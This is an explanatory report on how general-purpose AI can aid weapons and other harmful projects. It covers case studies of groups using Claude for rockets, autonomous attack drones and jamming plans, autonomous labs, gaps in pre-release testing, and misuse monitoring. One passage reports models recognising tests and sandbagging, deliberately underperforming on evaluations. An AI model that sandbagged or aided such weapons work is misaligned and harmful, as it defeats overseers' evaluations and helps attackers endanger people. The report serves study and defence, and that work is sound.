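A serious harmful project usually needs several kinds of expertise. Someone building a guided weapon has to choose a workable design, write the software, obtain the parts, assemble them and test the result, and few people are good at all of this. Anthropic points out that improving any step in finding, tracking and striking a target has typically taken experienced analysts or highly trained engineers. A general-purpose AI system can help with many of the steps at once, which may matter more than its skill at any one of them.

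### Why gains at several stages multiply

Suppose a project has five stages: research, design, software, materials and testing. A small group has a 0.3 chance of completing each stage, and success at one stage doesn't affect the chances at the others. The group must complete all five, so its chance of finishing is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 percent. An AI system then raises the chance at some stages to 0.8. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the pattern.

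| Stages that AI improves | Calculation | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3^5 | 0.24% |
| One | 0.8 × 0.3^4 | 0.65% |
| All except materials | 0.8^4 × 0.3 | 12% |
| All five | 0.8^5 | 33% |

A tool that helps with one of the five stages makes success about 2.7 times as likely, but the group would still almost certainly fail. A system that helps with all five makes success 135 times as likely, because the gains multiply. This raises the chance of success by more than 32 percentage points, whereas adding together five single-stage gains of 0.4 points each would give only about 2 points.

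One neglected stage can also limit a project's overall chance of success. Even if AI made the other four stages certain to succeed, a group with a 30 percent chance of getting the materials would still fail 70 percent of the time.

The stages of a real project are rarely independent. A group with money, discipline and a good engineer will probably do well at several of them. In the extreme case, three groups in ten can complete every stage and the other seven can complete none. The average chance of success at each stage is still 0.3, but 30 percent of projects succeed, compared with 0.24 percent when the stages are independent. If AI raises the number of capable groups to eight in ten, success becomes only 2.7 times as likely. AI's breadth therefore adds much less when the same strengths decide every stage.

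In the example, the group also gets only one try at each stage. With five independent tries, each with a 0.3 chance of success, it would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time. An agent makes it easy to try again in software, where a failed test may take a few minutes, but the group loses a rocket each time a rocket test fails.

The Federation of American Scientists similarly treats security risk in general as threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may increase all three at once. If each rose by half, the risk would be 3.4 times as high.

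### Four weapons projects

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes four groups that used Claude to develop conventional weapons or the software that controls them. All four already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware or software they were working on.

| Project | What the group already had | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| A guided rocket and two missile programmes, Yemen | Knowledge of the weapons, a flight computer and a rocket to fire | A field test that appears to have failed |
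| A swarm of attack drones, Russia | A small team of specialist freelancers with university ties, plus circuit boards and rented computing power | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real boards |
| An anti-torpedo system, China | A system of its own to develop, and probable ties to a defence manufacturer | A specification, a long proposal and parts of the control software |
| Software for planning attacks on air defences, China | A defence researcher's knowledge, links to military institutes and a separate AI model on an internal network | About 16 software modules, revised through 12 versions |

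The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to develop guidance, navigation and control software. Its members ran several instances of Claude at once and assigned one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the first one's code. A reviewer that is the same model as the programmer may well miss the same mistakes, so this is probably a weaker check than review by a second engineer.

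Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. However, the group had already built a set of simulation tools that runs offline, so when Anthropic banned its accounts, it kept some of what it had gained.

The Russian drone project needed the widest range of skills. The freelancers had Claude work on drone coordination, camera-based steering, sound detection, low-level code for the drones' chips, and a small onboard language model that would choose between attacking, observing and returning. They also trained an image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine. They designed the drones to pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. A conventional team would probably have needed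 several specialists to do this work.

Anthropic's account of the swarm describes simulation and circuit boards but no flight. In the company's simulator tests, even the best model hit a moving vehicle on fewer than half of its launches, so working code for such a drone would be far from a reliable weapon. The freelancers said they had Russian state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had done only ordinary freelance work.

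Much of the Chinese anti-torpedo project was paperwork, which mattered because a weapon has to be approved before it is built. The user had Claude draft a technical specification meant to win a manufacturer's approval, a proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison with American systems based on public information. After each draft of the proposal, Claude played a hostile expert reviewer, and the user revised the text in response. Claude also wrote parts of the software that would aim and time the weapon.

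The other Chinese project produced software for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The software estimated what each radar could detect, ranked targets and scheduled jamming flights against them over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and missile batteries. Claude built everything from the physics to the user interface. The software only produced plans, so its value would depend on the accuracy of its data and on forces that could carry out the plans.

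Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview that the models wouldn't have been as good at improving drone or missile software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). This is plausible, but the cases don't show how much the groups gained. Anthropic saw what the Yemeni group typed into Claude but had only a limited view of the rest of the programme, so it can't tell whether the rocket would have flown better or later with human programmers.

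The group in the invented example was weak at every stage, unlike any of these groups. A group with a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each of four stages, but only 0.3 at software, has a 12 percent chance of finishing. Raising its software chance to 0.8 increases that to 33 percent, a gain of about 20 percentage points. The same help gave the weak group only 0.4 points. Help with a single stage therefore matters most to groups that already have nearly everything else. The Yemeni group, which had a rocket ready to fire, looks much more like one of these than like the weak group.

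Breadth still matters to such groups because they lack different skills. The Yemeni group wanted programmers, one Chinese user wanted a proposal writer and a critic, and the Russian freelancers wanted help in half a dozen technical fields. One subscription could supply all of this. A project with fewer specialists also has fewer people who might refuse to take part or tell someone about it.

### Laboratories that return results to the model

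The Yemeni group took the result of a physical test back to Claude and asked what to change. Legitimate laboratories now do this routinely, with robots carrying out the tests. An AI system designs a set of experiments, robotic equipment runs them, instruments measure the results, and the system uses them to design the next set.

In an especially well-documented project published in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots run experiments that people order remotely. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of in living cells. GPT-5 chose which mixtures to test, a program checked that the robots could make them, and the results went back to GPT-5.

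In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that after six rounds of experiments in six months, the best mixture produced a gram of a harmless fluorescent protein for $422, compared with $698 for the best published method. They put the total at 36,000 mixtures, including 29,527 in the six main rounds. Only two of the 480 plates in those rounds had serious design errors. On one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and every mixture contained two sugars but nothing that could make protein.

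Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. His praise is better evidence than the companies' own, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, just after people had given the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing Jewett's method. Ginkgo's staff had also improved the DNA and the cell extract. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the work covered one protein and one production system and still needed experienced operators.

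Ginkgo's staff, rather than GPT-5, programmed its robots. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents do the programming too. A user gives the agents a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of its equipment. The agents build a simulated copy of the room, work out which abilities are missing, write control code and practise the robot's movements in simulation before trying them on real equipment.

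In a test at the University of Toronto, the agents made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. They sent 236 commands to a liquid-handling robot, then directed a robotic arm through 19 stages to move the samples between machines. A person supplied the initial information and approved the plan. The agents were too slow to reason through every movement while a chemical reaction was under way, so they saved the sequences that worked as ordinary programs. The same approach worked best for balancing a simulated robot dog. The test combined research, software and machine control, but one experiment is a small sample.

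*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that Google has tested a similar loop with a liquid-handling robot. The system designed molecules, tested them and changed its designs in response to the results. At one point it appeared to have found a better molecule, but a comparison with control samples showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

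Other laboratories have run much longer experiments. AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 types of instrument through over 11,000 steps, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) had an agent plan measurements of very thin semiconductors, operate the cooling equipment, analyse the data and write a report. Some runs lasted six days.

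Connecting an AI system to a laboratory is also becoming easier. Scientists who want to automate experiments usually have to write code and coordinate many instruments. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) presents an agent that lets them describe the work in ordinary language. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced the Model Hardware Standard, a common format for telling AI agents what a device can do and what its safety limits are. The company says the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used it to run one kind of drug-response experiment about three times faster. These are early results from Anthropic and its partners, and the company is still developing its safeguards against physical misuse.

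None of these laboratories was trying to make anything dangerous, but the loop that finds a cheaper way to make a harmless protein could in principle improve a harmful product if someone gave it that goal and could measure the result. OpenAI says its work with Ginkgo may have implications for biosecurity. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that some American lawmakers and biotechnology leaders already regard autonomous laboratories as a critical dual-use capability.

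### Whether materials, skill and organisation still decide the outcome

An AI system can suggest a good experiment that nobody can carry out. GPT-5 recommended several enzymes to Ginkgo, but most weren't for sale, so the team left them out. People also had to prepare the ingredients and load them into the machines. Harmful projects may face tighter limits, since suppliers and governments control some of the materials. If the chance of getting the materials in the invented project were 2 percent instead of 30 percent, raising the chance of success at each of the other four stages to 80 percent would bring the overall chance to only 0.8 percent.

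These projects also still depend on practical skill. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors caused by foaming samples as software bugs until researchers guided it to the physical cause. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make new materials day and night, a jammed rack can stop the work until a graduate student logs in remotely to fix it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cites a study in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent in a laboratory.

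A jam is at least easy to notice. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) focuses more on silent failures, such as contamination and mixed-up samples, which can produce results that look normal. The A-Lab's best-known early paper reported that the lab had made dozens of new materials, but it needed a correction after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new. A secret weapons project would have fewer outsiders to catch such mistakes, although its staff could discover some when the weapon didn't work.

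AI agents are starting to automate some of this skill. Bai and colleagues' agents worked out how to load samples into a chemical analysis machine designed for human hands, which meant opening a spring-loaded drawer and placing a plate to within a millimetre. They learned through physical trials, using cameras and force sensors, and saved what they learned, a form of tacit knowledge, as a program that let the robot repeat the task. But someone still had to provide the robot, the machine and a room where failed attempts did no serious damage.

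Some of what an organisation provides seems easier for AI to replace. Claude reviewed code for the group in Yemen and criticised proposals for the anti-torpedo project, work that would otherwise have required colleagues. It couldn't supply a launch site, a budget or a customer. At least two of the four weapons projects appear to have had links to established institutions, which suggests that such support still mattered.

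The laboratory trial with novices comes closest to an experimental test of the multiplication argument. Novices with AI did better than those without it on nearly all the small steps. If these gains had multiplied as in the invented example, more of the novices with AI should have finished the central tasks. That didn't happen, but so few people finished that chance could have hidden a real effect. The result also fits the view that one persistent obstacle, such as choosing the right materials, can cancel many small improvements.

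AI's breadth probably matters most to groups that already have materials and practical skill but lack several kinds of specialist. For a group without the materials and skill, better plans and software may only bring it to the difficult stage sooner. Even the "normal technology" view described by the Federation of American Scientists, which regards AI as powerful but manageable, counts the spread of capabilities to more people as a main risk. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many groups have the materials and skill but lack the specialists.

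Robotic laboratories could increase that number, but at present they mostly replace skilled workers with expensive equipment. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a Ginkgo system that cost $47 million. A smaller automated setup for studying cattle microbes needs only two staff members but still cost $1 million. Ginkgo's cloud service lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, receive a price and have the robots run it, without buying the equipment. However, anyone who wanted to use the service for a weapon would have to send the experiment to Ginkgo, which could read the order.

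## Why harmful uses are hard to anticipate

Ginkgo can read an order before its robots run it, but the developer of a general-purpose AI system decides whether to release a model before seeing any requests from the public. The developer has to guess what people will try, and the usual method for doing so works best for harms that are already well known.

### How developers look ahead

A developer usually starts with threat modelling, which means describing who might cause harm and how. For example, the developer might consider a person with little training who wants to recreate a known virus. The developer then works out what help this person would need from an AI system and tests whether the model can give it. Many of the real tasks are too dangerous to try, so testers often use safer proxy tasks that require similar skills. The developer also sets a threshold, a level of ability at which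 it will add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) justifies the tests on the grounds that a model that fails the proxy tasks probably can't help with the real harm either, which gives the developer an argument for releasing it without heavy safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives an example of a threshold a developer might set, which is to treat the risk as unacceptable if a system could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks.

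Twelve companies published or updated plans of this kind in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though the plans differ in which harms they cover and where they set the thresholds. The tests led several developers to release models with extra safeguards that year, because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains that the argument for releasing such a model may depend on its safeguards, because the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability to help.

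### Harms that nobody listed

Boko Haram, an extremist group in Nigeria, was losing fighters at the trenches around military bases. One of its commanders had seen a film in which a motorcycle jumped a bridge, so he asked a chatbot how his riders could clear the trenches, and it gave him instructions. Mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, the riders practised, and the group captured a base. Ingram recounts this in *The handler was the app*, citing a study for which Antonia Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. Former fighters may misremember or exaggerate, and it is unclear how much the chatbot's instructions helped beyond the riders' practice. But few developers would think to test a model for advice on motorcycle jumps, and a stunt rider could ask for the same advice.

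Developers may foresee a harm and still overlook an ability that contributes to it. In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of targeting, the intelligence work of identifying and locating people. In one test, models had to work out where photographs had been taken, without web search or location data. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres across 6,000 photographs. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, had a median error of 151 kilometres, but they saw different pictures, so the comparison is rough.

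In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub in Cape Town, while two other Claude models confused it with a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand. Anthropic thinks the Mythos models are so good at identifying locations because they have better vision and know more about the world. A developer would want both improvements for ordinary reasons, and neither would seem harmful.

### How fast the combinations grow

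Suppose a developer lists 20 skills that its AI system has, and any harmful project draws on four of them. There are 4,845 possible combinations of four skills. If the next model has one more skill, it can be combined with any three of the old ones, which adds 1,140 combinations. A 5 percent increase in skills therefore increases the number of combinations by almost 24 percent. A tester who checked one combination every working day would need about 19 years for the original list and another four and a half for the new skill.

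These numbers measure the size of the search, not the risk. Most combinations, such as translation, bookkeeping, recipe writing and chess, are useless for causing harm. If one combination in a thousand were dangerous, the original list would contain about five, and the new skill might add one, several or none. The count also leaves out how likely anyone is to attempt a project, how much damage it would do and whether the person could get the materials.

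Testers can also take shortcuts. They can test the 20 skills separately, then use a few long tasks to test how well the model links them together. If every dangerous project needs one particular skill, they can concentrate on the 969 combinations that include it. But testing skills separately can mislead, because an error in one part of a task can ruin the next, as when a drone hit a wall because Claude's map was faulty. Real skills are also much harder to separate and count than the 20 in this example. The example gives good reason to expect testers to miss some harmful uses, but it doesn't show whether those uses are serious.

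### Why tests miss abilities

Testers may miss a harmful capability because they make too few attempts. Suppose a model completes some harmful task on 2 percent of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing only failures (0.98^10), while someone who makes 200 has a 98 percent chance of at least one success. This matters most for software, where attempts are easy to repeat. Users can also let a model spend more computing power on each answer, which particularly helps with complicated reasoning, so a user with a large budget may get more out of a model than its testers did.

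A weak scaffold can also hide an ability. Language models working alone did poorly in the robot tests of July 2026, but much better when they supervised a competent controller. Privacy limits may have had a similar effect when Anthropic tested whether models could work out where people lived from a week of their Twitter posts, using a public set of old, anonymised posts. For 135 of the 1,697 users, at least one of six models chose a location within a kilometre of home, though about 23 of these were probably luck. To protect privacy, Anthropic limited what the models could search for and restricted attempts to identify anyone. It is wary of testing them without these limits, though a stalker would not be, and it suspects that they would do better.

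Tests can also overstate ability. On multiple-choice questions, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut that wouldn't work in practice. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and adapt their approach to the model. Bengio and colleagues note that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. They warn against treating a search that found nothing as proof that the risk is low.

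Models increasingly recognise some tests as tests and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. In experiments, some have also performed below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a serious problem for Google DeepMind's argument, because a model that deliberately fails a proxy task gets the same score as one that can't do it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks a dangerous ability, although these experiments don't establish that any developer has released a model with one hidden in this way.

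Even an accurate result goes out of date, because people keep improving models after release by fine-tuning them, giving them better tools and building better scaffolds. The operators of the November 2025 espionage campaign had to build their own scaffold around Claude, but according to Anthropic, publicly available software now reproduces much of it. Some changes barely show up in test scores. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models fine-tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed.

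Another weakness of thresholds is that developers usually set them for one harm or one ability at a time. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only if a model at least doubles someone's chance of completing a task. A project has four independent stages, and the model raises the chance of success at each from 30 to 50 percent. Every stage is below the threshold, but the chance of finishing the whole project rises almost eightfold, from 0.8 to 6.3 percent. Some governments instead set thresholds by the computing power used to train a model. These become less useful when models improve by using more computing power after training.

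### Conventional weapons came late

Developers have studied biological and computer misuse much more than conventional weapons. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published both its tests of targeting and drone software and a report on people who had used Claude for real weapons projects. It focused the tests on drones because its investigators had caught people working on them. It also added classifiers to block weapons requests after finding the misuse.

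The number of possible combinations is a poor excuse for this delay. Armies were already using drones on a huge scale in Ukraine, and early in 2026 Anthropic had offered Claude for a Pentagon drone competition. People at the company clearly knew that a language model might be useful for military drones, but they seem to have given other dangers priority.

*Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, argues that AI companies should consider how probable a threat is as well as how bad it could be. The companies have hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and funded outside work on them, but have done far less about guns and explosives, which terrorists use to kill thousands of people every year. Many terrorist attacks fail because of incompetence or bad logistics, and an AI system could help attackers overcome both.

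An attack that would kill 100,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year causes ten expected deaths a year, the same as an attack that kills 20 people every other year. A developer that looked only at the worst case would ignore the second attack. There is still a good argument for putting mass-casualty weapons first, since a society may never recover from the largest disasters and nobody knows their probability very well. That argument justifies spending more on biology, but not waiting to address conventional weapons until somebody has misused a model to work on them.

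Outside testers have begun to check models for harmful uses. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the agency's investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce feasible plans for conventional attacks in spring 2026, each within 12 hours. The information wasn't new, so the gain was mostly in speed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of the models' responses in the pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity. Both results show what models will write, but neither measures how much more a real attacker would achieve with their help.

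*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effects will add up gradually. If so, developers who watch for one dramatic new ability could miss much of the harm.

Anthropic's tests still cover only part of what its investigators found. They cover small drones, but nothing close to the Chinese anti-torpedo system or the software for planning attacks on air defences. The company mentions undersea and space warfare as areas where better software could matter, and says it needs to develop more tests.

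### What gives earlier warning

Testing the parts of a task separately can show progress before a model can do the whole task. Suppose a task has five parts, and a model succeeds at four of them 95 percent of the time but at the fifth only 5 percent of the time. It completes the whole task on about 4 percent of attempts. If a new model raises the fifth part to 95 percent, the success rate for the whole task rises to about 77 percent. This would surprise someone who had tested only the whole task and so didn't know that the earlier model was weak at just one part.

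Drone-Bench splits drone surveillance up in this way. It also gives a second kind of warning, because models' average performance trails their best run by about six months. Anthropic and others can therefore use a single good run to anticipate what models may soon do consistently. The six-month gap is an estimate from one benchmark, and progress could speed up. The gap is also less reassuring when an attacker needs only one success, because they can use the best run straight away. Splitting up tasks also works only for harmful uses that someone has already thought of.

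Incident reports can reveal those tasks. The company that runs a model sees requests that governments and academics don't, so its reports can correct other people's lists. After some attack actions fit no category in MITRE's catalogue, Anthropic argued that shared frameworks must change as fast as the attacks they describe. However, the September threat report covered cases going back to December 2025, so the public learned of some of them about nine months late. Anthropic had shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. Bengio and colleagues consider the general lack of incident reporting a major reason nobody knows how well current precautions work.

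Interviews can uncover misuse that AI companies did not notice or did not publish. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) writes that former Boko Haram members, interviewed in summer 2025 and early 2026, said they had begun using AI years earlier. But interviews are slow, and they depend on people who have left a group and are willing to talk.

Forecasts are meant to identify harmful uses before incidents occur, but they vary a lot in quality. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) criticises policymakers who predict the effects of new technology from fictional scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. A vivid story can make an unlikely event seem probable, and it is rarely specific enough to be proved wrong.

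Juelich and several co-authors, including the computer scientist Stephen Casper, tried to avoid this in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask which decisions led to it. Alongside two fictional scenarios, the paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI might happen. Interviewed by Pazzanese (2026) for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to move later.

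One of the predictions, as Casper summarised it, is that the attacker will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. It's hard to see what would count against this short version, because almost any model is either open-weight or closed, and after an attack most people would conclude that a closed model's safeguards had been poor. The prediction would be easier to prove wrong, and more useful, if it defined poor safeguards in a way that people could apply before an attack. The paper also leaves out conventional attacks, including the kind that Juelich's interviews were about. Still, the list of predictions gives companies and governments specific claims to challenge now, and Casper hopes it will either help prevent an attack or lead to a better-informed response.

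The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) on questions such as the likelihood of an AI catastrophe and the cost of cybercrime. Researchers can check forecasts of cybercrime losses against later estimates, but forecasts of rare disasters are much harder to check. If one person puts the chance of a major attack next year at 1 percent and another puts it at 5 percent, both expect a year without one, and it would take decades of such years to show who was closer.

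### Whether safety is a property of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this effort is misdirected. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that companies, researchers and policymakers wrongly assume that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The position-estimating code for a crop drone illustrates their point. It becomes dangerous only when someone puts it in a weapon, and the model may never receive that information. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) quotes their conclusion that defences against misuse "must primarily be located outside models".

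*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues for regulating the most capable models, but acknowledges that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that its developers can't see. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) raises a similar problem with safety tests, most of which examine isolated requests and answers without considering who is asking or why.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions do belong in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. A blanket rule that puts them all in the model, or all outside it, is unhelpful. Bengio and colleagues cite research that supports putting some precautions in the model, in which developers filtered a model's training data to keep out knowledge about biological threats. If a model lacks an ability, no user can draw on it, at least until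 someone adds it back.

This is the best argument for testing before release. A test can't establish what a user intends, but it can help a developer decide how to release a model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing every model both with and without its safeguards. If the unprotected model has a dangerous ability and the protected one consistently refuses to use it, the developer may be able to offer the model safely through its own service, with restrictions. The same result would be a reason not to publish the model's parameters, because users could then remove the safeguards. Testing matters most for open-weight models, since the developer can't take them back if a later test finds a problem.

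Narayanan and Kapoor are right about general skills such as programming, which no developer could remove without ruining the product. Their argument is weaker for narrow knowledge with few legitimate users, and for abilities that models don't have yet. But models reliably fail at fewer and fewer dangerous tasks, so developers will be less able to rely on a lack of ability. Tests will then be more useful for helping people outside the company decide what to prepare for. For example, Anthropic's drone tests give security planners some idea of how accurately AI-written software can drop a payload, but the tests can't show whether a user wants to deliver medicine or drop a grenade.

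## Why misuse is hard to detect

Tests before release can't reveal what a user intends, so AI companies also monitor how people use their models. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers monitoring as one of five current safeguards. Monitoring is hard to do well because harmful requests are rare and often look like ordinary work. A company that reads enough of a user's work to tell the difference will also read a lot of private material unrelated to misuse.

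### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider is a company that runs a model on computers it controls and gives other people access. It can record each request, the model's answer, any tool calls and their results. It also knows where an account connects from, what email address the user gave and how the user pays. These details can link accounts that seem unrelated. For example, Anthropic traced the account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application to network addresses that a group of banned accounts had also used.

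But an account isn't always used by just one person. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of the suspected ShinyHunters attackers used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, so the requests seemed to come from the key's owner. Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's.

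A provider can't see other companies' records either. In April 2026, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude played the personas, while other companies' models suggested replies for the studio's human workers and made profile pictures. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

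AI providers also cannot see what happens offline. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform runs on local computers with its own AI models. Anthropic ended the engineering help by banning the consultant, but it could not switch off the platform.

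### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence and other harm. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave, using tools such as classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and software that compares files with known illegal material. When a system flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer examines it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for a closer look or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. The user can appeal. The company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

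OpenAI says human reviewers are necessary because an automated system may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing "intent or nuance". But people can also struggle to judge intent. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. The Decoder reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, but management decided that the posts didn't show a credible and imminent risk. The company banned the account without alerting the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, the same user killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February.

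The user had also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria for going to the police and would now refer the original account. OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it treats the risk as imminent.

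The classifier worked in this case, but the failure came later, when people had to decide what the posts meant. It is hard to say how bad that decision was without knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. A lower threshold for alerting the police might have prevented the attack, but it would also lead to police visits to the homes of people who were writing fiction or venting.

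Bans are far more common than police referrals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These totals don't measure misuse, because they include accounts banned for breaking other terms or for using Claude from an unsupported country. Users appealed 398,000 of the more recent bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, or 10.6 percent, up from 3.3 percent in the earlier period.

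Only about 3.5 percent of banned accounts appealed, and successful appeals amount to 0.4 percent of all bans. These figures don't give the true error rate, because although someone with a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal, someone banned by mistake may also switch to a competitor instead of appealing.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. For example, if one in 100,000 requests is harmful, a classifier that catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would, in 10 million requests, flag 95 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. These rates are illustrative.

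| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is correct. At five minutes per alarm, one reviewer would need more than four years of full-time work to check them all, and a popular service might receive the next 10 million requests within days. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every harmful request, which would add only five true alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of harmless requests, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 95 true ones, and roughly 9 percent of alarms would be correct.

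How much a false alarm matters depends on how the provider responds to it. Classifiers check every request to Anthropic's Fable models, and Anthropic sends most blocked requests to a less capable model, which may still answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many would be legitimate. Being blocked this way is annoying for a biology student, but the same error rate would be indefensible if every alarm led to a ban or a call to the police.

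Account history can greatly change the odds that a flagged request is harmful. In the example, the classifier is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one (95 percent divided by 1 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 95. For a request from an unknown user, the odds start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to 95 to 99,999. If an account has links to a group that the company has already banned, and one in 100 of its requests is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 95 to 99. These odds are almost even, which is high enough to justify a human review.

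This is one reason companies look at more than single requests. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

Repeated flags are a less reliable way to find such patterns than they seem, because false alarms tend to fall on the same people. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone who sends only harmful requests. If each flag were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds that the account was harmful by 95, and three flags on three requests would raise the probability to about 90 percent. But a vaccine researcher writes about dangerous viruses all day, and the classifier might flag half of that researcher's harmless requests. Each flag would then multiply the odds by only 1.9, and three flags would leave the probability of harm at about one in 15,000.

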